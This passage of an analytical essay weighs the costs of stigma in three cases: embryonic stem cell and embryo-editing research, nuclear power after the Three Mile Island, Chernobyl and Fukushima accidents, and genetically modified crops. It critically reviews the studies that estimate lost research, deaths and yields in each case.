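James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998, from embryos that IVF patients had donated. Supporters of embryo research had long expected a hostile reaction. The New Atlantis' *The Stem Cell Debates* describes a mid-1990s meeting, held as Republicans were about to take control of Congress, where government science advisers discussed how to influence public opinion so that the research could get federal money. Congress instead barred federal funding for any research that created or destroyed embryos. In August 2001 President Bush allowed federal grants for work on existing stem-cell lines but not on new ones, and he did not restrict private or state funding.

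Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated what this did to American research. They took 16 core papers on human embryonic stem cells and counted the later papers that cited them, separating those whose main contact was in the United States from the rest. For comparison they used 51 core papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. It was also a breakthrough of 1998, American scientists had pioneered it too, and no policy restricted it. Leaving aside their adjustments for each paper's age and the calendar year, the estimate is a ratio of ratios:

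R = (S_US / S_other) ÷ (N_US / N_other)

S is the growth in citations to the stem-cell papers after the policy, and N is the growth in citations to the RNA papers. If stem-cell citations doubled in the United States and quadrupled elsewhere, while RNA citations tripled in both places, R would be 0.5, meaning American stem-cell research was half of what the comparison predicted.

The actual shortfall was about 51% in 2001, 59% in 2002 and 2003, and 29% from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 it was no longer statistically significant. The 25 leading American universities lost about 33% on average and had almost recovered by 2004, while other American institutions lost 46% and recovered only in part. Funding explains much of the difference. Harvard set up a stem-cell institute in 2004, had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, and kept its embryo work physically separate from federally funded work.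 Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell behind only in 2001.

The 2001 figure is hard to attribute to the policy. Furman and colleagues estimate that it takes six months to a year to go from starting a project to publishing it, so a decision announced in August can't have halved that year's output. They suggest that uncertainty after the 2000 election was partly responsible, but that uncertainty came only in December 2000, which is also late to explain a drop in 2001. The method also compares American research with foreign research, so when Britain, Israel and several Asian countries increased their support, some of their growth would have appeared as an American shortfall. The later figures are more convincing, because a comparison with unrelated papers from the same journals gave similar results.

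Funding policy is also an imperfect proxy for stigma. Bush's decision released federal money for a field that had never received any, and the amount was about $24 million in 2005. The decision reflected an objection to destroying embryos, and most of the research it affected did not involve cloning. Most importantly, a funding rule limits even scientists who feel no shame about their work, while stigma should also deter scientists who are not subject to any rule. Donors gave Harvard tens of millions of dollars and several states provided their own funding, which suggests that the field was controversial but not disgraced. The study therefore measures what happens when a government withholds money for moral reasons and other funders are willing to provide it.

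Research cloning had more trouble from fraud and biology than from stigma. In 2004 and 2005 Hwang Woo-suk of Seoul National University claimed to have made stem cells from cloned human embryos, including 11 lines that matched patients. His university's investigators found that he had fabricated the results. He had used more than 2,000 human eggs, some of them from junior researchers in his laboratory, which gave weight to the UN declaration's clause against exploiting women. Stigma doesn't explain the fraud, because South Korea had treated Hwang as a national hero. He also failed despite having money, official support and a huge supply of eggs, which suggests that stigma was not the main obstacle. A team in Oregon made stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, after learning from work on monkeys how to keep the eggs from developing too early.

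By then scientists had a substitute. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka of Kyoto University turned mouse skin cells into cells very similar to embryonic stem cells by adding four genes. In 2007 his group and Thomson's both did the same with human cells. Reprogrammed cells match the patient and can be made without eggs or embryos. One of Yamanaka's four genes can cause cancer, but scientists soon found ways to do without it.

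Yamanaka has said that he wanted an alternative to using embryos after he looked at one through a microscope and thought of his daughters, so moral unease helped produce the method of making stem cells from skin. But he chose his candidate genes from those active in embryonic stem cells, so a ban on all embryonic stem cell research might have delayed that method. The stigma on cloning probably did little harm to medicine, because scientists could make similar cells from skin six years before they first made human stem cells by cloning. Restrictions on embryonic stem cells in general did more harm, mostly before 2004 and at universities without rich donors.

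### Whether the restraint covers edited embryos

Editing an embryo's DNA crosses much the same boundary as cloning, because someone has designed the child, and the child's descendants inherit the changes. The UN declaration also asked governments to forbid genetic engineering contrary to human dignity. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point. He wanted to make them resistant to HIV, although doctors already had reliable ways to keep a father with HIV from infecting his child. A third child from an edited embryo was born later. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

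The stigma did not stop He Jiankui, who seems to have expected admiration. It may have encouraged him to work in secret, where fewer people could criticise a poor design. Several American scientists knew of his plans and did not report them. In January 2026, He Jiankui told *The New York Times* that the three children were healthy, but Zimmer reports that nobody has independently evaluated them. As of 2026, theirs were the only publicly known births from edited embryos, according to *Build-A-Baby* in Viterbi Conversations in Ethics.

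American companies now openly pursue the same goal. In August 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie told NPR (2025) that she wanted to do it "in the light, with transparency". The Stanford bioethicist Hank Greely objected that when a start-up moves fast in reproduction, "the things you are breaking are babies" (NPR, *The tech behind genetically modified babies is getting a reboot*, 2025). Tie's first company closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and she started another, Origin Genomics. In September it was testing its method on cells in New York (Stein, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies*, 2026). The chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase has invested in a rival, Preventive, and a co-inventor of one of the newest editing methods advises it, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance*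 (2026).

Embryo editing is improving faster than cloning has. In 2020 Dieter Egli's group at Columbia University tried to repair a mutation that causes blindness with CRISPR, but the repair failed in about half the embryos, some of which lost a whole chromosome. In June 2026 the group reported that base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting through both strands, caused no such damage. Some embryos still ended up with a mixture of edited and unedited cells. A clinic could miss this because it can safely test only a few cells of an embryo.

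Few couples need embryo editing to avoid passing on disease, because most can screen their IVF embryos and choose a healthy one. Undark cites an estimate that editing could help in fewer than a dozen American births a year, though it might help thousands of couples in sub-Saharan Africa avoid passing on sickle-cell disease. Max Berry, the co-founder of another biotech company, told a meeting in Berkeley in 2025 that the real use was enhancement, such as making babies taller or cleverer. Scientists doubt that editing can do much for intelligence, which depends on many genes, but the hope attracts investors in a way that cloning a child never has. This supports the view that weak demand accounts for much of the restraint on human cloning.

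In the United States, the main constraint on the companies is law. For about ten years Congress has attached a rider of roughly 100 words to its spending bills, forbidding the Food and Drug Administration to consider trials that involve edited embryos. Stigma still has some effect through suppliers and colleagues. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts, which licenses the newest editing tools, prohibits its licensees from using them to make heritable changes in people. An article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society describes scientists who privately favour embryo editing but, with He Jiankui's fate in mind, are too timid to say so. Kuran and Sunstein's theory predicts such silence, which makes the expert consensus against editing look firmer than it is. The silence also keeps people who could say which experiments would make editing safer out of the debate.

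Preventive has considered working in the United Arab Emirates, and Berry has suggested implanting edited embryos abroad. He thought a well-funded team could do this within one to two years. In 2025, three scientific and industry bodies for gene and cell therapy estimated that the necessary safety research would take much more than a decade. American stem-cell scientists also turned to foreign partners when the US government withheld funding, but they were working with cells in a dish. A company that moves a pregnancy abroad would put a child at risk where American regulators couldn't inspect the work or require anyone to monitor the child's health.

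## Natural experiments in nuclear power

Unlike human cloning, nuclear power was already an established industry when the fight over it peaked. The world had 363 reactors running in 1985, and the number has since grown only to about 440. Wherever opponents stopped or closed a reactor, other sources had to supply the electricity, so researchers can measure the harm those sources did.

The slowdown has three main explanations. An organised anti-nuclear movement spread through Europe and North America in the 1970s. In 1975, for example, protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in West Germany, which the utility never built. Accidents followed at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Meanwhile, reactors became more expensive and demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected.

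The effects of protest, accidents and regulation on nuclear power are hard to separate because an accident wins support for protesters and gives regulators reasons for new rules, which raise costs. Nobody has found an event that changed the strength of the anti-nuclear movement and nothing else. Studies of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl compare the periods before and after an accident, so their estimates include the effects of everything else that changed at the time. Studies of Germany and Japan measure what happened after reactors closed, which is easier to establish, but they do not show how much stigma contributed to the closures.

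### Fear of nuclear waste

The earliest research on nuclear stigma relied on surveys. In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain, about 90 miles from Las Vegas, as the only candidate for a permanent nuclear waste storage site. Nevada then funded research on how this might affect its economy. Paul Slovic, James Flynn, Robin Gregory and their colleagues asked thousands of Americans what came to mind when they thought of an underground site for storing nuclear waste. Most answers were negative. "Dangerous" and "death" were among the most common.

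The team also asked residents of Phoenix for their images of various cities and states, and to rate each image as good or bad. The ratings predicted where people wanted to go on holiday and, to some extent, where they said they had gone when interviewed again more than a year later. About one in ten associated Nevada with something nuclear, usually weapons tests, and these people tended to like it less. The researchers concluded that a nuclear waste store could drive away tourists, conventions and retired people if it made nuclear images more common.

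William Metz of Argonne National Laboratory doubted that survey answers predict behaviour. He looked at places that had hosted nuclear weapons plants for decades and found no lasting damage to their economies. He also pointed to Las Vegas, which boomed while the government exploded more than 900 nuclear devices at a nearby test site. Growth alone cannot settle the dispute, but Metz was right that people's first associations are weak evidence of what they will do years later.

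House prices are better evidence because buyers are spending their own money. In the 1990s, trains carried spent reactor fuel across South Carolina. Kishore Gawande and Hank Jenkins-Smith found that homes near the route in urban Charleston County lost about 3% of their value. They found no loss in two other counties, one of which had hosted a nuclear weapons plant since the 1950s. Stigma seems to have had a real but small effect on prices, and a weaker one where people were used to nuclear work.

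The Yucca Mountain repository never opened, so nobody can test the forecasts for Nevada. The Obama administration abandoned the project in 2010, largely because of opposition in the state. About 90,000 tonnes of spent fuel remain in pools and steel-and-concrete casks at dozens of sites around the country. This storage has a good safety record, but someone has to guard and maintain it indefinitely. The government has also paid utilities more than $10 billion in damages for failing to take the fuel away.

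### Germany after Fukushima

Germany provides the best natural experiment, because the Fukushima accident in Japan changed German politics but had no physical effect on German reactors. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had agreed around 2000 to phase out nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed that decision within days of the accident, as about 250,000 people protested. Eight of the 17 reactors shut immediately, and two more had shut by the end of 2017.

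Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated what would have happened if those ten reactors had kept running. Comparing the years before and after 2011 would be misleading because coal became cheaper and wind and solar power grew quickly over that period. They therefore trained a machine-learning model on about 4.5 million hourly observations to predict each power plant's output from demand, weather, fuel prices and the availability of other plants. They ran the model once with actual conditions and once with the closed reactors supplying electricity at 80% of their capacity. The difference between the two runs is the estimated effect of the closures.

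Hourly output figures for individual plants were available only from 2015, so the model estimated output for earlier years. When tested on data not used to fit it, the model explained 61% of the variation in hourly output and 93% of the variation in annual output, which matters more for estimating deaths.

The closures removed about 53 terawatt-hours (TWh) of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal replaced 28.5 TWh of this, imports 10.2 TWh and gas 8.3 TWh. Lignite, an especially dirty coal, replaced most of the rest. German coal output did not rise between 2010 and 2017, as defenders of the phase-out point out, but if the reactors had kept running, the new wind and solar plants could have displaced coal instead.

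Jarvis and colleagues put the net cost of Germany's nuclear phase-out at $12.2 billion a year. About 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution, valued at $7.9 million each, accounted for $8.7 billion. Higher operating costs added $1.6 billion and carbon emissions $1.8 billion, while the benefit of fewer accidents and less waste was only $0.2 billion. In the journal version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) gave a range of €3 billion to €8 billion.

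Exchange rates explain little of the difference, since €8 billion was about $9 billion in 2017. The total depends far more on how analysts estimate deaths and value a life. In the working paper, valuing a life at $3 million reduced the total to $6.4 billion. A second method, based on air pollution monitors near the plants, put the cost of the deaths at $4.3 billion instead of $8.7 billion, which implies about 540 deaths a year. Choices like these could easily account for the lower range. The conclusion that the phase-out did more harm than good holds under all of these choices, but 1,100 deaths is closer to a high estimate than a central one.

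A large enough risk of disaster could still justify the policy. Jarvis and colleagues calculated that the phase-out would cost about $250 billion over 21 years, and that the Fukushima accident may cost up to $750 billion. The closures would break even if they prevented a one-in-three chance of a similar accident in Germany. One estimate they cite gives a 50% chance of such an accident somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors, so its share of the risk over 21 years was at most about 1%. Even if the phase-out cost €3 billion a year, the chance would have to be around one in ten for the closures to break even. With a 1% chance and the original estimate of $250 billion, the accident would have to cost $25 trillion, several times Germany's annual economic output.

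The Fukushima accident and the anti-nuclear movement both contributed to Germany's phase-out. People in France and Britain saw the same pictures from Fukushima, but both countries kept most of their reactors. The agreement of 2000 would also have closed several of the German reactors before 2017, so Fukushima is not to blame for the whole cost of the phase-out. The accident gave an old and well-organised movement the chance to restore a policy it had already won once. The movement's success did not depend on people knowing what the phase-out cost, and more than 81% of Germans supported it in a 2015 survey. Deaths caused by coal plants are also harder to blame on anyone than a meltdown would be, because no particular death can be traced to a particular plant.

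### Cold homes and hot rooms in Japan

Within about a year of the Fukushima accident, Japan had shut all 54 of its reactors, which had supplied around 30% of its electricity. Utilities burned more imported fuel and raised their prices, with the largest increases in regions that had relied most on nuclear power. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2020) used these regional differences to estimate the effects of higher prices. Households used less electricity as prices rose, and more people died in very cold weather. They estimated that the price increases caused about 1,280 deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of the population, or roughly 4,500 nationwide if the rest of the country responded similarly.

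Neidell and colleagues compare this with 130 deaths that scientists project from radiation and 1,232 from the evacuation. They conclude that giving up nuclear power probably killed more people than the accident. But closing other reactors could not undo the Fukushima accident, so the deaths from the closures should be compared with the toll of accidents the closures might have prevented, which is much harder to estimate.

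The summers may have been deadlier than the winters. In *Energy Saving May Kill*, He and Tanaka (2023) studied the Japanese government's electricity-saving campaigns, whose targets varied by region. Deaths rose where the targets were higher, mainly on very hot days, because people used less air conditioning. The estimate was about 7,710 early deaths a year, according to Bloomberg's *Power Conservation May Lead to Higher Mortality Risk, Study Says*. He and Tanaka attribute most of the saving to appeals and social pressure rather than prices, so a campaign that told elderly people to keep cool might have prevented many of these deaths even with the reactors shut.

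Some of the shutdown was reasonable, because inspectors had good reason to check whether other operators had been as careless as Fukushima's. An independent commission called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster". The plant had a 5.7-metre sea wall, while the Onagawa plant, which was closer to the epicentre, stood on higher ground behind a 14.7-metre wall and shut down safely. Stigma and distrust more plausibly explain the length of the shutdown. Courts and local governments blocked some restarts for years, and only 12 reactors were running again by February 2024.

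### The reactors that nobody built after Chernobyl

Estimates become much less certain when researchers count reactors that never existed. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, compared the growth of nuclear power before and after Chernobyl in 34 countries. In their simplest comparison, the average country added 0.301 fewer reactors a year after the accident. They multiplied this by the number of countries and years:

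0.301 × 34 × 38 ≈ 389 missing reactors

Almost all of the decline in nuclear plant construction after Chernobyl was in democracies. Satellite images showed less haze over cities after a nuclear plant opened nearby, and Makarin and colleagues estimated from this that each plant saved about 816,000 years of life. They estimated that the decline led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide, but they caution against taking that figure literally.

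Another reason for caution is that the calculation combines a count of 389 reactors with a pollution estimate for a whole plant, and many plants have two or more reactors. The United States had 93 reactors at 54 plants in 2023. At that ratio, 389 reactors would make about 226 plants, and the estimated loss would fall to roughly 184 million years of life.

Timing is a larger problem. Reactors take about seven years to build on average, so by 1986 most of those that would have opened in the late 1980s were already under construction or had never been ordered. Chernobyl could have delayed projects that were under way, and *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023) finds longer delays in democracies. But an immediate drop in openings after 1986 must also reflect decisions that utilities made in the 1970s.

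Makarin and colleagues give better evidence about who took advantage of the fear. In the election cycle of the Chernobyl accident, American fossil-fuel companies' campaign donations rose about 40% relative to those of other firms. After the accident, but not before, members of Congress were less likely to vote for nuclear power when they received more of this money. In Britain, Labour MPs sponsored by mining unions increased their anti-nuclear speeches by about 1.5 a year relative to other MPs. The average MP gave one such speech every four years. The sponsored MPs did not start talking more about hospitals or clean water, so general concern for public health is an unlikely explanation.

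This evidence shows that a stigma can benefit people who sell the substitute. In Germany, the nuclear phase-out raised operating profits from hard coal plants by 64%, which may have softened opposition from utilities that owned both coal and nuclear plants. But the evidence does not show that donors or miners stopped reactors. Parliament rarely voted on nuclear power, and in Congress the average share of pro-nuclear votes was higher after Chernobyl than before it.

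With fewer new reactors, countries kept old ones running for longer. Makarin and colleagues estimate that the average reactor in a democracy became 3.75 years older relative to those elsewhere, and that the predicted risk of an accident rose by about a quarter of the average risk. The risk figures come from a model based on age and design, and leave out many of the improvements operators made to old plants. Even so, a movement that blocked new reactors without closing old ones prevented the use of newer designs, which can cool themselves without pumps or operators.

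### Three Mile Island and the missing patents

The Three Mile Island accident exposed people living nearby to an average of 1.7 millirem of radiation, less than they would normally receive in two days. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* that the reaction to the accident deprived the United States of about 200 reactors. They repeat an anecdote that President Carter, who had worked on naval reactors, privately thought the accident was minor but would not say so because he feared the anti-nuclear wing of his party.

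One study used synthetic control, a method that combines other countries into a weighted average resembling the United States before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Any gap that opens afterward is the estimated effect of the accident. The weighted average had 284 reactors in 2020, while the United States had 96. But the match was poor even before the accident, with 49 reactors in the weighted average in 1970 and 78 in the United States. The countries that kept building included France and the Soviet Union, where the state planned the industry and private investors could not cancel orders.

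Makarin and colleagues attribute 173 missing American reactors to Chernobyl. These are largely the same reactors that Poberejsky and Gex attribute to Three Mile Island, so the two estimates cannot both be right and should not be added together.

The patent evidence is weaker still. Poberejsky and Gex found that patents in a category called "obtaining energy from radioactive sources" fell from about 250 a year worldwide to around 30 in 1980, and they estimate that about 350 are missing today. That category mainly covers atomic batteries and other uses of radioactive materials. Reactors and nuclear power plants have their own categories, where patenting did not collapse. Research usually takes years to produce a patent, so such a sudden fall in one category may also reflect a change in how patent offices classified or recorded patents.

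Poberejsky and Gex nevertheless infer that new reactors would now produce about 4,000 megawatts each, three times as much as current models, and that nuclear power could have prevented 2.3 million deaths by 2020. France, Japan, South Korea and China all continued to build reactors after 1979, but none built one close to that size. Without the assumed technical progress, the estimate falls to 1.23 million deaths prevented, which still assumes that the 200 missing reactors would have been built.

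American spending on nuclear research fell steeply, from nearly $6 billion in 1979 to about $0.5 billion in the late 1990s. Much of the early decline was in research on breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they use. President Carter had turned against them in 1977, two years before the Three Mile Island accident, because the plutonium they produce can be used in bombs.

### Construction costs, interest rates and demand

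The American industry was in trouble before Three Mile Island. Construction permits peaked at 23 in 1974, and about 40% of all reactor cancellations came before the accident. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and the accident. Demand for electricity had been growing by about 7% a year, but that growth slowed sharply after the 1973 oil shock. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016) also treats the accident as one factor among several. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (2016) reviews an earlier statistical study, which found that economic development was an important reason for countries to build reactors.

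Interest rates did particular damage because a utility borrows for years before a reactor earns anything. If it spends money evenly over n years at an interest rate i, each dollar of construction has cost K dollars by the time the reactor opens:

K = [(1 + i)^n − 1] ÷ [n × ln(1 + i)]

A reactor that costs $1 billion to build over ten years will have cost $1.29 billion by the time it opens if interest is 5%, and $1.86 billion if it is 12%, a typical rate for the early 1980s. Five more years of construction add about $0.2 billion at the lower rate and nearly $0.8 billion at the higher one. Delays from lawsuits and changing rules therefore added the most cost when interest rates were high, so it makes little sense to ask whether protest or interest rates caused the failure of a project that faced both.

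Opposition may be partly responsible for nuclear power's high costs. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) compares American states and finds that nuclear plants cost more to build where politics was more favourable to environmentalism, while coal plants did not. High wages should have raised the cost of coal plants in those states too, so they are unlikely to explain the pattern. But construction costs also rose in France, where opponents had much less influence, so opposition cannot explain all of the increase.

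The most recent American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, had federal support, low interest rates and little local opposition. Their cost rose from an early estimate of $14 billion to more than $30 billion. The builders had started no new reactors for decades and had lost much of the skill required. Stigma may have contributed to that gap. China, which never stopped building, has recently finished reactors in four to six years for about $2 billion each.

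In the United States, the Three Mile Island accident probably turned a slump into a halt. Of the 94 reactors under construction at the time, 42 never opened, and regulators issued no further construction permits until 2012. The accident must account for some of the lost reactors, but there is no good evidence that it accounts for 200.

### Deaths per unit of electricity

Our World in Data, a research website based in Oxford, has combined several studies of deaths from accidents and air pollution:

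| Source of electricity | Deaths per TWh |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Oil | 18.4 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

The fossil-fuel figures rely on European research from 2007, so they overstate deaths from plants with modern filters and understate deaths in countries with dirtier plants and denser populations. The nuclear figure includes deaths from the Fukushima evacuation but only a few hundred deaths from Chernobyl. Estimates of how many people Chernobyl will eventually kill range from about 4,000 to 60,000, because nobody knows how dangerous very small doses of radiation are. Reactors have generated roughly 100,000 TWh, so the highest estimate would raise the nuclear rate to about 0.6 deaths per TWh.

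Other sources replaced nearly all of Germany's lost nuclear electricity, so applying the accounting rule means comparing the harm per TWh. Dividing 1,100 deaths by 53 TWh gives about 21 deaths per TWh, or about 10 with the lower estimate from pollution monitors. Nuclear power would be that dangerous only if it had killed at least a million people so far.

In Japan, the deaths from cold and heat count as lost benefit, because nothing replaced the electricity that people stopped using.

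If wind and solar power alone replace a reactor, deaths are about the same, so the choice should depend on cost, speed and reliability. Under the most pessimistic estimate of Chernobyl's death toll, closing reactors would save lives if gas supplied less than about a fifth of the replacement power, or coal less than about 2%. Few countries that closed reactors before 2020 could have met that condition. A country with plenty of wind, sun and storage might meet it in future, though it would usually save more lives by closing its coal and gas plants first.

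### What opponents got right

Opponents improved nuclear safety before any of the three famous accidents. In 1972 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, challenged the emergency cooling systems of new reactors at public hearings. Some government engineers shared its doubts, and regulators issued stricter rules the next year.

Fear of disgrace improved safety too. After Three Mile Island, American utilities realised that another accident at any plant could ruin them all, so they set up an institute to inspect one another's reactors. Emergency shutdowns became rarer, and the average reactor's output rose from about 60% of its maximum in 1985 to 90% by 2000. After Chernobyl, countries adopted stronger safety laws and installed faster shutdown systems, according to GZERO Media (2026). Governments also promised to notify one another of accidents. Engineers would have wanted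 most of these reforms without any stigma, since they addressed what had gone wrong, but public pressure made them harder to refuse.

The public was also right to distrust official assurances. The Soviet government waited 36 hours before telling local residents about Chernobyl. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that people came to associate nuclear accidents with corruption and secrecy, and both Chernobyl and Fukushima gave them good reason to. Engineers have calculated that older reactors should suffer serious core damage at most once in 20,000 years of operation. Five large power reactors have melted down in about 20,000 reactor-years, or one every 4,000. Three of those were at Fukushima and had a common cause, but the record is still worse than engineers calculated.

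The studies of lost reactors also leave out weapons proliferation. India's first nuclear explosive, tested in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Keeping German reactors open would have added little to this danger, since Germany already had the technology under international inspection, but building hundreds more reactors around the world might have added a lot, especially if countries had also started to separate plutonium from the spent fuel.

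The early cost estimates also ignored the danger of war. Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine in 2022. In February 2025 a drone tore a hole in the shelter over the ruined Chernobyl reactor, as the British environmentalist Porritt (2026) recounts in *CHERNOBYL + 40*.

### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

Several governments have recently changed their minds about nuclear power. In May 2025 Belgium's parliament repealed its 2003 phase-out law, and Denmark began to reconsider its 1985 ban. Taiwan closed its last reactor that month. In August 2025 about 74% of voters in a Taiwanese referendum favoured restarting the reactor if it was safe, but turnout was too low for the result to count.

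In 2026, war in the Middle East exposed Europe's dependence on imported oil and gas. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, called turning away from nuclear power "a strategic mistake", according to Fortune's *40 years after Chernobyl, Iran war pushes world toward nuclear again* (2026). Nuclear power's share of Europe's electricity had fallen from about a third in 1990 to 15%.

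Public opinion has moved the same way. Gallup found that 62% of Americans favoured nuclear energy in 2010, 44% in 2016 and 61% in 2025. Makarin and colleagues attribute the fall to Fukushima, but support was still 57% in 2012, a year after the accident. Most of the drop came later, when gas was cheap. In Germany, 59% of people polled in April 2023 thought it was wrong to close the last three reactors, which shut that month. Russia had cut off most of its gas supply to Germany the year before.

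These changes suggest that the stigma on nuclear power depends partly on how people see the alternatives. It weakened when people came to associate fossil fuels with high bills, climate change and dependence on hostile governments, and it could strengthen again after another accident. It was also never as strong as the taboo on poison gas, which few governments openly propose to abandon.

The owner of Three Mile Island plans to restart the reactor that did not melt down and sell its electricity to Microsoft. That reactor ran until 2019, when it closed because it could not compete with cheap gas. The owner has renamed the plant the Crane Clean Energy Center, presumably because the old name still puts people off.

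Porritt thinks the revival will fail on cost and speed, since developers can install solar panels in months while a reactor takes about eight years. That comparison leaves out the cost of supplying electricity at night and in winter, but he is right that changing policy does not produce reactors quickly. The Carnegie Endowment adds that governments need lasting public confidence to find sites and build on them. Closing a reactor is also hard to undo. In October 2025, while other countries were reconsidering their bans, demolition crews blew up the cooling towers at Gundremmingen in Bavaria, where one of the ten reactors in the German study had shut in 2017.

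## Field data and cost models for genetically modified crops

Farmers can change seed every season, whereas a utility can't easily reopen a reactor, so opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops had to keep shoppers, shops and governments on their side year after year. They have done so in most of Europe since the late 1990s. Farmers elsewhere now grow GM crops on about 200 million hectares, which provides plenty of field data on the crops that were planted. There is no such data on the crops that weren't, and the best-known estimate of what the opposition cost comes from a model.

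### A stigma on a method of breeding

To make a GM crop, scientists insert a gene, often from another species, into a plant's DNA. Most GM crops have one or both of two traits. Bt crops carry a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* and make a protein that kills certain insects. Herbicide-tolerant crops survive a weedkiller, usually glyphosate, so farmers can spray it over the whole field. Other GM plants resist a virus or contain more vitamins. These plants have only the method in common, and their risks and benefits depend on the trait.

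The campaign against GM crops stigmatized genetic engineering as a method. In 1992 Paul Lewis, an English professor at Boston College, suggested the name "Frankenfood" in a letter to *The New York Times*. *Why Frankenstein is a Stigma Among Scientists* (Nagy, Wylie and colleagues, 2017) explains that people apply the Frankenstein story selectively, mostly to sciences that seem to create or alter life. They are selective even within genetic engineering, and few object to the insulin from modified bacteria that diabetics have used since 1982. Patients could see how the insulin helped them, whereas the first GM crops mainly benefited farmers and seed companies.

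British shoppers bought GM food at first. In 1996 two supermarket chains began selling a tomato purée labelled as genetically modified, and it sold well because it was cheaper. But in March that year the government admitted that infected beef had probably killed people, which made official assurances about food hard to believe. American GM soybeans arrived a few months later, mixed with ordinary ones, so shoppers could not avoid them. In 1998 a biochemist, Árpád Pusztai, said on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats. The Royal Society later judged the experiment too flawed to support this. The frozen-food chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own-brand products in 1998, and most large British chains followed within about a year.

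From October 1998 to May 2004 the European Union approved no new GM crops. Five governments, including those of France and Italy, said in 1999 that they would block approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing, but no law imposed the freeze. Since 2004, food in the EU has needed a label if more than 0.9% of any ingredient is GM. Labels were meant to give people a choice, but supermarkets mostly avoided selling anything that needed one. European farmers still grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. But Europe imports millions of tonnes of GM soya a year to feed livestock, and meat and milk from those animals need no label. The stigma therefore did more to keep GM crops out of European fields and off labels than out of the food chain.

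### What the safety reviews found

In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences reviewed about 900 studies and found no evidence that GM foods on the market were riskier to eat than conventional ones. The European Commission had reached a similar conclusion in 2010 from 130 research projects it had funded. These findings apply to crops that had already passed safety tests. In the 1990s an American company put a Brazil nut gene into soybeans, found that the protein could cause allergic reactions, and abandoned the product. The evidence therefore supported testing each new crop, but not treating them all as dangerous.

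The evidence better supports two other objections, which concern herbicide-resistant weeds and companies' control of seed. Farmers who spray the same herbicide every year favour the weeds that survive it, and more than 50 weed species now include plants that resist glyphosate. Many American farmers have gone back to older weedkillers such as dicamba, which can drift and damage neighbouring crops. Four companies sell about half of the world's commercial seed, and farmers who buy patented seed are usually not allowed to save any of the harvest to replant.

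Neither problem comes from genetic modification itself. Breeders have also made herbicide-tolerant sunflowers and oilseed rape without inserting genes, and these crops encourage resistant weeds in the same way. European farmers can grow them without a GM permit.

### Yields, pesticides and profits

*A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014) combined 147 studies of GM soybeans, maize and cotton that reported original data from farm surveys or field trials. On average, GM crops reduced pesticide use by 37%, raised yields by 22% and raised farmers' profits by 68%. The gains were larger in developing countries. *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops* (2015), a review that draws on the same data, reports that insecticide use on Bt crops fell by 41.7%. Herbicide-tolerant crops did not significantly reduce the quantity of pesticide used,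 because they are meant to make spraying easier.

Profit can rise by a larger percentage than yield because profit is what remains after costs. Suppose a farmer sells $100 of cotton and spends $70 growing it. If sales rise by 22% and more expensive seed adds $2 to the costs, profit rises 67%, from $30 to $50.

Critics of such averages point out that farmers choose whether to buy GM seed. If more skilled or better-off farmers adopt it first, some of the benefit that surveys attribute to the seed will be due to those farmers' skill or wealth. Researchers in Bangladesh avoided this problem by randomly assigning about 1,200 farmers to grow either Bt eggplant or a conventional variety. The Bt farmers harvested about 50% more and spent over a third less on pesticides. This is the best evidence that the benefits of at least one GM crop are real, though eggplant suffers unusually badly from a pest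 that Bt controls.

Field trials can also compare plants that differ mainly in the inserted genes. A 2018 meta-analysis of 21 years of maize data, *Impact of genetically engineered maize on agronomic, environmental and toxicological traits*, used such comparisons and found a yield gain of 10.1%. The maize studies in Klümper and Qaim's data imply a gain of 18.1%. The 2018 paper suggests that the gap may come from book chapters and unpublished reports, which it excluded. Results also varied by country, from 5.6% in Spain to 24.6% in South Africa. Insect resistance raises yields only where insects would have eaten the crop, so an average cannot show what a particular country lost by refusing such crops.

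The benefits can also fade. In 2020 the entomologist Keshav Kranthi and the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone reported that Indian cotton farmers were spending more on insecticide than before they adopted Bt cotton. One major pest had become resistant, and other insects had multiplied. They credited much of India's increase in cotton yields to fertiliser. Their findings are a good reason not to project early gains decades ahead. But comparing spending before and after adoption can't show how much farmers would spray today without Bt cotton.

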